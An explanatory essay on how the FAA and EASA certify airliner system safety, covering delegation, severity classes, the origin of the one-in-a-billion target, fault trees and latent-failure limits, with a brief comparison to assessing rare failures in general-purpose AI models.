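# How civil aviation certifies safety with probability targets and process evidence, and what that offers AI

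## How an aircraft design gets certified

Before a new type of airliner can carry passengers, an aviation authority has to approve its design by issuing a type certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues these certificates in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues them in the European Union. A manufacturer that wants customers in both places gets a certificate from one authority and asks the other to validate it. The type certificate covers only the design, so the factory needs a separate production approval and each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate.

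When certifying a design, regulators look for a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less, for any failure that would kill many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than a century to log a billion hours, so such a rate can't be measured in a test programme. Regulators instead accept calculations based on the failure rates of parts, records of how the engineers did their work, and the judgment of experienced people about what the calculations and records leave open.

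Developers build general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, for many tasks rather than one specified function. Like aircraft makers, they have to worry about rare, severe failures that testing cannot rule out, and aviation has decades of practice in approving designs under that condition. The comparison is far from perfect, because people can choose inputs to make a model fail, and nobody understands a model's workings the way engineers understand a hydraulic pump.

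### The applicant shows, the regulator finds

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, known as part 21, any interested person may apply for a certificate, and the applicant bears the burden of proof. It must show that the design complies with every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it has shown this, and supply a statement certifying that it has complied. The applicant does its own inspections and tests, including checks that materials, parts and assembly match the drawings. It may present an aircraft or part to the FAA for the agency's own tests only after those checks, and it may not change anything between the checks and the FAA's tests unless the FAA allows it, because a test on a part that differs from the drawings is not evidence about the design being certified.

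The FAA examines the design and the results and must find that the product meets the requirements or, where it misses a provision, that other factors give an equivalent level of safety. For an aircraft, the FAA must also find that no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe for its category. This means that, at least on paper, the FAA can turn down a design that satisfies every specific rule.

By default, a design must meet the rules in force on the day of the application. If it has a novel or unusual feature that those rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements for that one product. The FAA handled new flight-control technology this way for years, then added general requirements for it to the regulations in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that also revised the main safety paragraph for aircraft systems.

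People outside the FAA make some of these findings. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* lets the head of the agency delegate the examination, testing and inspection behind a certificate, and even the power to issue it, to a qualified private person. The FAA can withdraw a delegation at any time for any reason it considers appropriate, and it can reconsider and reverse a delegate's actions.

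The FAA can delegate authority to individuals or, through an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), to a whole company. It proposed the ODA programme in *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2004) to widen what company delegates could approve, standardise their functions and open the scheme to more organisations. The ODA rules followed in October 2005. The Code of Federal Regulations defines an ODA unit as an identifiable group of at least two people within the authorized company who perform the FAA's functions. According to *Organization Designation Authorization*, by the law firm Adams and Reese, the company pays the unit members' salaries, but they answer to the FAA whenever they act on the agency's behalf. For a new type certificate, the FAA reviews the unit's data package and issues the certificate only if it agrees with the unit's conclusions.

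So one engineer at a manufacturer may prepare the evidence that a system complies, and a colleague may find, on the government's behalf, that it does. The people making the finding know the product, and the FAA does not have to duplicate the industry's expertise on its own staff. But the reviewer also works for a company with a schedule to meet. In December 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had shown how delegation can go wrong, Congress narrowed it. If the failure of an airliner feature could contribute to one of the two worst classes of outcome, the U.S. Code now bars the FAA from delegating the finding of compliance, or the review of the safety assessment, until the agency itself has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. Tasks that the FAA deems routine are exempt.

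### Which texts bind

The binding requirement is section 25.1309 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309). Part 25 covers transport category airplanes, the class that includes airliners. A failure condition is an effect that one or more failures or errors have on the aircraft or the people in it, and the most severe class is catastrophic. In the wording that took effect on 26 September 2024, each catastrophic failure condition "must be extremely improbable" and "must not result from a single failure". Less severe conditions have looser limits.

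The FAA's 2024 rule defines an extremely improbable condition in words, as one that nobody anticipates during the total operating life of all aircraft of the type, rather than by the well-known figure of one in a billion. The only probability figure in section 25.1309 is a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, which applies to certain failures that can go unnoticed.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from an advisory circular, which is FAA guidance that describes one acceptable way to comply with a rule. In the current circular on this requirement, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA translates "extremely improbable" into an average probability per flight hour on the order of 10<sup>-9</sup> or less. The FAA states that the circular lacks the force of law and that it will consider other methods applicants propose. The word "must" in the circular applies only to applicants who choose its method.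 Even then, the FAA may ask for more if it learns of circumstances in which following the circular would not produce compliance.

In Europe, EASA similarly publishes certification specifications for large aeroplanes, CS-25, along with guidance on acceptable means of compliance. CS 25.1309 is the counterpart of the American paragraph. The specifications are formally less binding than an American regulation, but an applicant has to meet them, or agree on an equivalent with EASA, to get European approval. Where the American and European texts differ, a manufacturer that wants both approvals has to satisfy both or obtain an exemption or a finding of equivalent safety. Almost every organisation that commented on the FAA's draft of the 2024 rule asked for closer agreement with CS-25, and the FAA moved its text in that direction.

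Below the regulators' guidance come standards that industry committees write. Four of them carry most of the weight:

- ARP4754B, from the engineering body SAE International, covers the development of aircraft and their systems.
- ARP4761A, also from SAE, covers methods of safety analysis.
- DO-178C, from the American standards organisation RTCA, covers software, and its core is a set of objectives for how a team plans, checks and records its work.
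- DO-254, also from RTCA, covers electronic hardware.

None of these standards is law. SAE issued its *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) to help engineers apply its systems standard, and cautioned them not to take the notice's contents as regulatory requirements. The standards get their authority from the FAA, which recognises them in its circulars as valid ways of showing compliance when applied correctly, and calls ARP4754 the industry standard of practice for complex or highly integrated systems. An applicant may propose another method but would have to persuade the regulator that it does the same job, which is a good reason to use the familiar one. An applicant with a complex design will also probably have to write a plan for its safety work and explain how it will make sure its people follow the plan. Once a voluntary standard is part of that plan, it becomes close to an obligation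 for that project.

### Parts that break and designs that are wrong

Random hardware failures happen when, for example, a pump wears out, a connector corrodes, or a memory chip stops working. Nobody can predict when a given pump will fail, but a large population of similar pumps fails at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can measure and use in calculations. Redundancy reduces the risk from these failures. If two pumps fail independently, each with a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a given flight, both will fail on about one flight in 100 million.

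A systematic error is a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code. If a programmer writes a comparison the wrong way round, every aircraft of that type has the mistake from the first day, and the same conditions will produce the same wrong result each time, without any part wearing out. Simple redundancy does not help, because three identical computers running that program will make the mistake together. A failure rate is also hard to give, because how often the error does harm depends on how often the triggering conditions come up, and the team could work that out only if it already knew of the error.

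The FAA's guidance distinguishes failures from errors. A failure is an occurrence after which a component no longer functions as intended. An error is an omission or a wrong action by crew or mechanics, or a mistake in development. Errors may cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures. It applies its probability figures only to hazards that are "statistically controllable", and it lists errors in requirements, design and implementation among the common causes that can disable several supposedly independent parts at once.

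In a simple system, an applicant can look for errors by testing or inspecting the system until its behaviour is completely characterised. The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing of an integrated or complex system may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states that the system and its neighbours can be in, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. The accepted substitute is development assurance, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the team has found and corrected its errors. The work must be more rigorous when the possible effect is more severe. The evidence consists of reviews, tests, and records that trace each requirement to the design that meets it, but it does not produce a failure rate. This is the weakest part of the process for anyone who wants numbers throughout, because an applicant can calculate that two computers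 will almost never break down together but has only a well-documented reason to believe that the program they share is right.

### Averages and worst cases

The one-in-a-billion figure is an average per flight hour. It is the number of times the failure condition is expected to occur over the operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. In practice, engineers usually divide the probability of the failure condition on a typical flight by the length of that flight.

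Averaging a failure's probability over all flights can hide a much higher risk on a few of them. Suppose a failure can happen only on one flight in a thousand, in some rare kind of weather, but has a probability of one in a million per hour on those flights. Averaged over all flights, the probability is one in a billion per hour, which looks acceptable, but passengers in the bad weather face a thousand times that risk. The FAA limits this averaging. If a failure condition belongs to a particular phase or operation, the applicant should meet the probability criterion under those conditions instead of spreading the risk over the whole flight. For conditions the aircraft is meant to handle, such as flying on instruments in cloud, the analysis should usually assign the conditions a probability of 1.

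A worst-case claim, by contrast, names a set of circumstances and holds that the bad outcome occurs in none of them, however unlikely each may be. The ban on catastrophic single failures is a claim of this kind. The applicant must assume that any single element, component or connection will fail during a flight, regardless of probability, and must show that the result is not catastrophic. The applicant cannot avoid this requirement by arguing that a certain valve breaks only once in a trillion hours. The FAA also counts any group of failures as one single failure if the applicant cannot show that they are independent.

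The ban has exceptions. An applicant need not consider a failure if any knowledgeable and experienced person would conclude without reservation that it would not occur, and the FAA forbids probabilistic methods in reaching that conclusion. The applicant also need not assume that a single failure coincides with operating or environmental conditions that are extremely remote or outside the aircraft's normal range of flight. The FAA may accept other exceptions case by case if the applicant properly justifies them. The limits of the rule's firmest guarantee therefore depend on judgment and, in places, on probability.

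Average probabilities suit causes that are not deliberate. Gusts, ice, lightning and birds occur at rates that do not depend on where a design is weak, and the FAA counts them among the external events that an analysis must consider. Its definition of external events excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. Someone who wants an aircraft to fail will look for the rare conditions in which it is vulnerable, and the rarity of those conditions in ordinary service offers no protection once that person has found them.

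### Judgment with a paper trail

The applicant argues for safety one failure condition at a time, and no document in the certification file proves that the aircraft as a whole is safe. People have to judge whether the list of conditions is complete, whether two failures are really independent, and whether an older system's good record applies to a new one. The FAA describes engineering and operational judgment as the basis of any showing of compliance, and its circular as a supplement. It treats a design that meets the probability targets as having "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" in its favour. A calculated probability of 10<sup>-9</sup> is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

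Pilots are the clearest example. The FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew error numerically. Instead, the applicant consults pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists about whether a crew would recognise a warning and could reasonably be expected to act on it in time. If so, and if the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew always takes the correct action. This is a large step from judging that a competent crew should manage, and it depends entirely on how well the people consulted anticipated conditions in the cockpit.

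The analysis is more than opinion because the applicant cannot choose which questions to answer. For every analysis, the FAA lists what to consider: possible failures and their causes, damage from outside the system, several failures with a common cause, failures that nobody notices, mistakes in requirements and design, errors by crew and mechanics, warnings to the crew, and the effects at each stage of flight. Someone other than the author then reviews the answers, either at the FAA or in the company's ODA unit. How independent that review is depends on who does it.

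The applicant also has to record its answers. It should identify and justify its assumptions, data and methods, and trace the work that led to each conclusion. If it cannot validate an assumption that the result depends on, it should add margin to the analysis or the design, or show that the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were inaccurate. If an assumption turns out to be false in service, even long after the certificate is issued, engineers can use the record to look up which conclusions depended on it.

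## How the severity of a failure sets its allowed probability

How unlikely a failure must be depends on how much harm it would do, so safety work on a new design starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list everything the aircraft and its systems do and ask what would happen if each function failed. The FAA wants applicants to do this before any detailed analysis, and early enough for the results to influence the design.

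### From functions to failure conditions

The engineers list the aircraft's functions, such as slowing down on the runway and showing the pilots their airspeed, rather than its parts. This list doesn't depend on how the systems are built, so the work can begin when there is little design to analyse. The engineers then repeat the exercise for each system, where the results do depend on the architecture, and for equipment that is dangerous in itself, such as pressure bottles and chemical containers.

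For every function, a safety assessment covers how the aircraft could lose it and how it could misbehave. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind that can force a landing aircraft into the ground. The software may be complex, but the system fails by giving false alerts, misleading information or no prediction at all. Misleading information can be worse than none, because a crew knows not to trust a blank display. The FAA's first circular with numerical limits, *System Design Analysis* (1982), warned that even equipment no regulation requires, such as engine performance displays, could be hazardous if it misled the crew without warning.

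The engineers then work out the effects on the aircraft, the pilots, the other people on board and, where relevant, people on the ground such as mechanics. Bad weather or a long flight to the nearest airport can make a failure worse, while a second system that does the same job can make it milder. The engineers also have to consider failures together, because losing all the airspeed displays in cloud is an emergency even if losing one of them is only a nuisance.

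### The five classes

The engineers put each failure condition into one of five classes, and the class determines the highest probability the condition may have. The FAA's current circular sets out the classes roughly as follows.

| Class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on people | Allowed probability in words | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None that matters for safety | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit |
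| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Slightly more work for the pilots, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | 10<sup>-3</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | Significantly more work for the pilots, distress or possibly injuries among passengers | Remote | 10<sup>-5</sup> to 10<sup>-7</sup> |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins | Pilots too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few other people | Extremely remote | 10<sup>-7</sup> to 10<sup>-9</sup> |
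| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft | Multiple deaths | Extremely improbable | 10<sup>-9</sup> or less |

The higher figure in each range is the limit, so a result below the range also complies. For minor conditions, the range is only a reference, and the applicant doesn't have to calculate a probability.

The verbal definitions match the numerical probabilities reasonably well. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft of a type and each flies 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. A condition with a probability of 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour would then have about a 6% chance of ever happening, which suits "extremely improbable". At 10<sup>-7</sup> it would happen about six times, which fits the FAA's definition of "extremely remote" as a few times in the life of the whole fleet. At 10<sup>-5</sup> it would happen about 600 times, or less than once per aircraft. The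 FAA's definition of "remote" allows "several" occurrences, which is a stretch for 600.

Each step between severity classes changes the allowed probability by a factor of 100, so the boundaries matter a great deal. The FAA counts two deaths as multiple fatalities. Under a literal reading, a failure expected to kill one passenger can be hazardous, while one expected to kill two is catastrophic and must be 100 times rarer. During the 2024 rulemaking, Canada's regulator argued that any death should make a condition catastrophic. The FAA declined because the change would have conflicted with its earlier findings, industry practice and European guidance. These are reasons to keep definitions aligned, but they don't explain why the limit should be so much stricter for two deaths than for one.

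### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, according to the FAA's history, the British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, or 10<sup>-6</sup> per hour. It estimated that roughly 10% of them came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems, so the probability of a severe accident from that source should be less than 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour.

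At first, the British applied that limit to all catastrophic failure conditions together. But adding up every hazard to check the total proved onerous and somewhat impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft would have no more than 100 catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share:

10<sup>-6</sup> severe accidents per hour × 0.1 from systems ÷ 100 conditions = 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour for each condition

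The accident rate had some basis in experience, but the figure of 100 catastrophic conditions was assumed to avoid a laborious calculation. If an aircraft has 1,000 such conditions, the same arithmetic allows each only 10<sup>-10</sup>. If the applicant still uses 10<sup>-9</sup> for each, the total allowance becomes 10<sup>-6</sup>, the entire severe accident rate that the British started with.

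The limit would be looser if systems caused a larger share of accidents. If they caused half of severe accidents, their allowance would be 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup>, and each of 100 conditions could have a probability of 5 × 10<sup>-9</sup>. With 1,000 conditions, the limit would be 5 × 10<sup>-10</sup>. A worse record leads to a looser limit because the British held systems to their existing share of accidents, without asking whether that share was acceptable.

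The count also depends on how finely engineers divide the conditions. An applicant that splits one condition into ten gets ten allowances of 10<sup>-9</sup>, and the FAA's guidance sets no limit on their total.

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982, with three categories of function instead of five classes of failure. It has kept the original values because, in its view, aircraft designed using them together with fail-safe design and engineering judgment have been acceptably safe in service. That service record supports the figure better than the derivation does, though it can't show how much of the safety is due to the figure.

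Regulators have also set different allowed probabilities for different aircraft. In a circular for small aeroplanes, the FAA wrote that probabilities different from those for airliners were justified, as part of an effort to make new safety equipment easier to install. For new types of aircraft that take off vertically, EASA sets the allowed probability of catastrophic failures at 10<sup>-9</sup> in its "Enhanced" category, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a body that promotes aviation safety.

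### What a small number cannot excuse

Before regulators used these probabilities, the FAA for years evaluated systems against a "single fault" criterion. In 1970 it revised its rules to cover multiple faults as well, because systems had become more complex and more critical. The probabilities were added to this principle, known as fail-safe design, and the ban on catastrophic single failures remained.

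The FAA lists eleven fail-safe design techniques, including backup systems, physical separation, crew warnings, and designs that direct the effects of a failure somewhere harmless. It says one technique alone is seldom enough.

Suppose an aircraft needs at least one of its two computers to fly, and each computer fails on average once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in 10 billion, which is well within the limit for a catastrophic failure. But if both computers share a power supply, losing that supply stops them both. A single failure would then be catastrophic, so the applicant has to provide a second supply or some other way to keep the aircraft flying, however reliable the first supply is.

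The ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe makes the probabilities easier to check. A manufacturer is unlikely to have a billion hours of experience with one kind of power supply, but it can learn from service records whether a computer fails about once in 100,000 hours. When a catastrophe requires at least two independent failures, engineers can get a very small probability by multiplying larger ones that they may be able to measure.

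The FAA's 2024 rule requires applicants to assess how system failures affect the loads on an aircraft's structure. Bombardier, Airbus, Canada's regulator and others wanted to exclude single failures that an applicant had shown to be extremely improbable, while Boeing agreed with the FAA that they should stay in. The FAA kept them in, saying that it has long refused to accept single failures as extremely improbable and that excluding them would reduce safety. The European counterpart doesn't explicitly mention single failures.

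The FAA handles some hazards outside section 25.1309(b), the paragraph that contains both the ban and the probability limits. Other rules cover fragments from a burst engine rotor, debris from a propeller and single failures in the brakes. The FAA also excluded jammed flight controls because it considered it impractical for applicants to calculate numerical probabilities for them. For some evacuation equipment, it relies on particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability, because it found that too many factors can lead to an evacuation to determine the probability of one.

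A single system is also acceptable in limited cases when it protects against a rare event. A cargo compartment, for example, may have only one system for detecting and putting out fires, because losing that system matters only if there is a fire. The FAA expects any single failure that disables such a system to meet the criteria for a major condition.

### What the figure means

The FAA writes "on the order of 10<sup>-9</sup>" because data on component failures usually aren't precise enough for accurate estimates. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit, so it may accept a calculated probability of 3 × 10<sup>-9</sup> for a catastrophic condition. For major conditions the factor is two, which allows 2 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. The FAA may accept larger factors case by case at very low probabilities, where many details of the method can affect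 the result. It still expects applicants to allow for uncertainty conservatively.

The FAA says that these values are not accident-rate goals or expectations. Although the British derived the figure from an accident rate, the limit applies to one failure condition at a time. If an aircraft type had 100 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at 10<sup>-9</sup>, the fleet of 1,000 aircraft described above would have about six catastrophes in its lifetime on average, even though any one condition would probably never occur. The calculation also leaves out crew errors and undiscovered design mistakes.

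A calculation generally isn't enough on its own, because both the data and the analysis are uncertain. It also isn't always necessary. For a very simple and conventional installation, experienced engineers may be able to reach the same conclusion from its redundancy, the independence of its parts and the record of similar systems.

### The weak point is the class

More severe classes require more work from the applicant. For a minor condition, a review of the design and installation is usually enough. For a major one, the applicant can often rely on service history or an analysis without numbers. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally need a detailed analysis that includes calculations. The class also determines how rigorous the development assurance must be. Yet the FAA describes the classification as "necessarily qualitative", and engineers first make it before much of the design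 exists.

A mistake in classifying severity can affect all the later safety work. If engineers classify a catastrophic condition as major, the limit rises 10,000-fold, from 10<sup>-9</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup>. The ban on single failures no longer applies, because it covers only catastrophic conditions. The analysis is shorter and the software work is less rigorous. The later documents can all be correct without revealing the problem, because their authors check the design against the wrong class. The best-known example is Boeing's misjudgment of MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX.

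An applicant can easily put a failure in too low a severity class by assuming that the crew will cope with it. The FAA says that crew action should not take the place of sound design, and it asks applicants to consider what would happen if the crew did nothing or responded late. If the effect would be severe, the applicant may have to give the crew better warnings and examine their likely response more closely, but the failure can apparently stay in the lower class.

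The FAA recommends that specialists from different disciplines help classify failures by severity and that the applicant consult the authority early. Tests or simulations may be necessary when the effects are complex. The applicant should also update the assessment as the design develops, but this helps only if someone notices that a change has made an old classification wrong.

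## How engineers calculate the probability of a failure

Once engineers know how rare a failure condition must be, they estimate how often it will happen. They start from smaller failures they can count, such as a pump that stops or a sensor that sticks, and calculate how often several would coincide and cause the larger one.

### Failure rates

Engineers calculate a part's failure rate by dividing the number of failures by the total hours that parts of that kind have run. If 20 pumps fail in 2 million hours, the rate is 10<sup>-5</sup> per hour. The FAA wants the rate to include failures from every cause. Where possible, it should come from the service history of the same or similar parts in the same or a similar environment.

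Many parts fail more often when they are new, because of manufacturing flaws, and again when they are worn. The calculation normally uses the steady rate in between, so the manufacturer may have to set replacement times for parts that would otherwise wear out in service. With a steady rate λ, the probability of a failure within t hours is 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>, which is almost exactly λt when the result is small. The pump above has a 2.5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> probability of failing during a 2.5-hour flight.

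A part can fail in more than one way. In some systems, a valve may be harmless if it sticks open but dangerous if it sticks shut. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects upward to the system and the aircraft.

The FAA considers an exhaustive part-by-part analysis infeasible for modern electronics. Engineers can instead analyse the functions of an electronic box, such as sending a command signal, and make up for the lost detail with pessimistic assumptions, for example that every failure of the box causes the condition they are studying. These analyses typically cover only the dominant failures, so engineers may overlook unusual ones. The FAA's example is an intermittent short circuit in the path of a monitored signal, which can stop the monitor from catching the fault.

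### Fault trees and cut sets

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from the failure condition down to the parts. Engineers write the condition at the top, ask what could directly cause it, and repeat the question for each cause until they reach failures whose rates they know. They join causes with "and" where all of them must occur, and with "or" where any one is enough.

Suppose a hydraulic system has a main pump, a standby pump and one fluid reservoir. It loses pressure if the reservoir leaks or if both pumps fail. These are the fault tree's two minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the condition at the top. The first contains a single failure, so if losing pressure would be catastrophic, the design breaks the ban on catastrophic single failures, however improbable a leak is.

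Engineers multiply the probabilities of the failures in a cut set to get the probability of that cut set, then add the results for all the cut sets to get the probability of the condition. The sum is slightly too high because it counts a flight twice if two cut sets occur on it, but this hardly matters when the probabilities are so small. Where the order of failures matters or the system moves between many states, engineers can use a Markov model, which follows the system from state to state as parts fail and mechanics repair them.

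### How long a failure can hide

The crew will probably notice if the main pump stops in flight, but if the standby pump breaks while idle, nobody may know until the next check. The FAA calls a failure latent if nothing detects or announces it when it occurs. The exposure time runs from when a part is known to work until it is next known to work.

Exposure time can matter as much as the quality of the part. Suppose both pumps fail at a rate of 10<sup>-5</sup> per hour and mechanics check the standby pump every 100 hours. On the last flight before a check, the standby pump has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken. The average chance over all flights between checks is about half that, so the probability of losing both pumps is about 5 × 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight hour. If an automatic test confirms before every flight that the standby pump works, the probability for the same two pumps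 falls to 2.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup>, which is 20 times lower.

The averaging follows the formula in the FAA's circular. Engineers calculate the probability of the failure condition on each of the N flights in the relevant period, such as the time between checks, and then divide twice:

average probability per flight = (P<sub>1</sub> + P<sub>2</sub> + … + P<sub>N</sub>) ÷ N

average probability per flight hour = average probability per flight ÷ average flight duration in hours

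If a failure matters only in one phase, such as landing, engineers divide its probability by one hour instead of the length of the flight. For example, if a condition has a probability of 5 × 10<sup>-9</sup> per landing, dividing by one hour leaves 5 × 10<sup>-9</sup>, which is normally too high. Dividing by 2.5 hours for a 2.5-hour flight would give 2 × 10<sup>-9</sup>, which the FAA might accept as being on the order of 10<sup>-9</sup>.

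The tree can also include weather and other outside events, and the circular lists probabilities that applicants may use without further justification. For example, it gives the probability of a cargo compartment fire as 4 × 10<sup>-8</sup> per flight. Some of the figures are uncertain. For the probability that the crew will need the stall warning on a flight, the list gives both 1 in 100, from in-service observation, and 4 in a million, from a Dutch study that the FAA sponsored. An analysis that uses the second figure produces a probability 2,500 times lower.

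### The FAA's worked example

The circular gives an example fault tree, with seven minimal cut sets, for a catastrophic condition on an aircraft whose average flight lasts 2.5 hours. In the table below, A1 to A5 are active failures, which can occur only during the flight in question, and L1 to L5 are latent failures. Instead of averaging, the example multiplies each latent failure's rate by its whole exposure time, which overestimates the risk. All probabilities are per flight.

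| Cut set | Probability of the active failures | Probability that the latent failures are present | Combined | Extra limits on latent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and L1 | 2.5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>-3</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>-9</sup> | Fails: L1 is hidden too often |
| A2 and L3 | 5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 10<sup>-5</sup> | 5.0 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | Fails: too much risk once L3 has occurred |
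| A4 and L3 | 2.5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 10<sup>-5</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | Fails: too much risk once L3 has occurred |
| A4 and L5 | 2.5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 10<sup>-5</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | Passes |
| A2 and A5 | 5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> and 2.5 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | None | 1.25 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | Do not apply: nothing is hidden |
| A3 and L4 | 1.6 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 10<sup>-6</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>-12</sup> | Passes |
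| A2, L1 and L2 | 5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>-3</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | Do not apply: it takes three failures |

In the first row, A1 has a rate of 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour and 2.5 hours of exposure per flight, so its probability is 2.5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> per flight. L1 has a rate of 4 × 10<sup>-6</sup> per hour and can go undetected for 1,000 hours, so the probability that it is present reaches 4 × 10<sup>-3</sup>. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 10<sup>-9</sup>.

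The seven rows add up to about 2.2 × 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight. Dividing by 2.5 hours gives about 0.9 × 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight hour, so the design meets the limit for a catastrophic condition. The FAA would still refuse it, because three of the rows break separate limits on latent failures.

The circular's version of the table contains misprints. In two places it gives the rate of a latent failure as 10<sup>6</sup>, or a million, per hour, but the neighbouring figures make sense only with 10<sup>-6</sup>. It also labels some per-flight probabilities as per-hour ones. Correcting these mistakes changes none of the verdicts.

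### Why hidden failures have their own limits

The extra limits apply to catastrophic conditions that need only two failures, at least one of which can stay hidden for more than one flight. Once the hidden failure has happened, the aircraft can keep flying without anyone on board knowing that one more failure would be catastrophic.

The first limit requires that, for each active failure, the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with it add up to no more than 1 in 1,000. L1 is the only latent failure that can combine with A1, and its probability of 4 in 1,000 is too high. Checking for L1 every 250 hours instead of every 1,000 would reduce that probability to 1 in 1,000.

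The second limit concerns the residual risk, which is the chance of catastrophe once the latent failure has occurred. Engineers add up the rates of the active failures that would then cause a catastrophe, and the total should be on the order of 10<sup>-5</sup> per flight hour or less. With L3 present, either A2 or A4 would cause one. Their rates are 2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> and 10<sup>-5</sup> per hour, which add up to 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. The FAA may accept twice 10<sup>-5</sup> as being on the order of the limit, but this total is three times the limit.

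An aircraft with an undetected L3 would have a catastrophe on about one flight in 13,000. The average looks acceptable only because at most about one flight in 100,000 takes off in that state. Checking for L3 slightly more often would not help meet the second limit, which assumes that L3 has already happened. The designers could make A2 and A4 rarer, add another layer of protection, or test for L3 before every flight so that it could not stay hidden for more than one.

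A design can meet both limits and still have too high a total probability of failure. A design exactly at both limits would have a probability of 10<sup>-3</sup> × 10<sup>-5</sup>, or 10<sup>-8</sup> per flight hour, ten times the acceptable level. In a simple case with two failures, if the hidden failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the residual risk must be at most about 10<sup>-6</sup> per hour. If the residual risk is 10<sup>-5</sup> per hour, the hidden failure's probability must be at most 1 in 10,000.

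The FAA added these limits to the American regulations in its 2024 rule. It acknowledged that its earlier regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft on which a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe. Those regulations also did not require inspections for dangerous latent failures, although manufacturers set up such inspections as industry practice.

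The change took a long time. Several advisory groups had proposed conflicting criteria, so in 2006 the FAA asked for a single consistent set. The group assigned to this finished its recommendations in 2010. EASA adopted them in January 2020, and the FAA published its own rule in August 2024.

The FAA first wanted to apply the 1 in 1,000 limit to every significant latent failure, meaning any that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. The avionics maker Garmin objected that the limit would then cover even a failure that was only one of five needed for an accident. The FAA moved the general limit into its circular as one acceptable method and kept it in the regulation only for the catastrophic combinations of two failures. Applicants must eliminate other significant latent failures where practical and otherwise minimize the time they can go undetected. At Garmin's request,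 the FAA also exempted latent failures from this duty if the design meets its probability limits even when the failure is assumed to be always present.

If two failures, one of them hidden, would be catastrophic in combination, the applicant also has to show that it is impractical to add more fault tolerance, such as a monitor that would reveal the hidden failure. The FAA prefers monitors to periodic checks wherever monitors are practical and reliable.

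### Multiplication needs independence

Multiplying the probabilities of two failures is valid only if one does not make the other more likely. In general, the probability that both occur is the probability of the first times the probability of the second *given the first*. The two computers described earlier each fail once in 100,000 hours and, if they are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in every thousand has a cause that also disables the other computer, such as a leak above their shared rack, the rate of losing both rises to 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour, which is 100 times higher and ten times the limit for a catastrophic condition. A cause this unusual might never appear in either computer's records.

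The FAA warns that independence may not exist in practice, and its circular describes three analyses for checking it.

- In a **zonal safety analysis**, engineers go through the aircraft one area at a time. They look for systems that are too close together, and for installation or maintenance work on one that could damage its neighbours. Different installers may route cables differently, so engineers have to consider that as well.
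- In a **particular risk analysis**, they take one outside event at a time, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre, a fire, lightning or leaking fluid, and follow everything that it could damage at once or in sequence.
- In a **common mode analysis**, they return to the failures that the fault tree multiplied together and look for a shared origin, such as a mistake in the specification, the same manufacturing fault in both units, or one mechanic repeating the same error on each.

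Two similar parts that carry similar loads can also wear out at about the same time, even without a shared power supply or a leak. The FAA asks applicants to consider this when they schedule maintenance for redundant parts whose joint failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

These analyses end in a judgment that the failures are independent enough for engineers to multiply their probabilities, or in a design change that makes them so. Otherwise the whole group counts as a single failure. None of the analyses produces a probability that the failures are dependent.

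I expect the largest errors in this part of the calculation, because a fault tree with a missing connection looks as complete as a correct one.

 

### Errors that get no number

The FAA treats mechanics much as it treats pilots. It does not ask engineers to estimate the probability that a mechanic will make an error, and the calculation may assume that mechanics correctly perform any reasonable maintenance task.

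The worked example depends on this assumption, because the figure of 4 × 10<sup>-3</sup> for L1 holds only if a check every 1,000 hours finds the failure. If the written procedure were flawed, mechanics could follow it exactly and never find the failure. After 60,000 flight hours, L1 would then be present on about one aircraft in five, and the first row of the table alone would give 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> per flight hour, about 20 times the limit.

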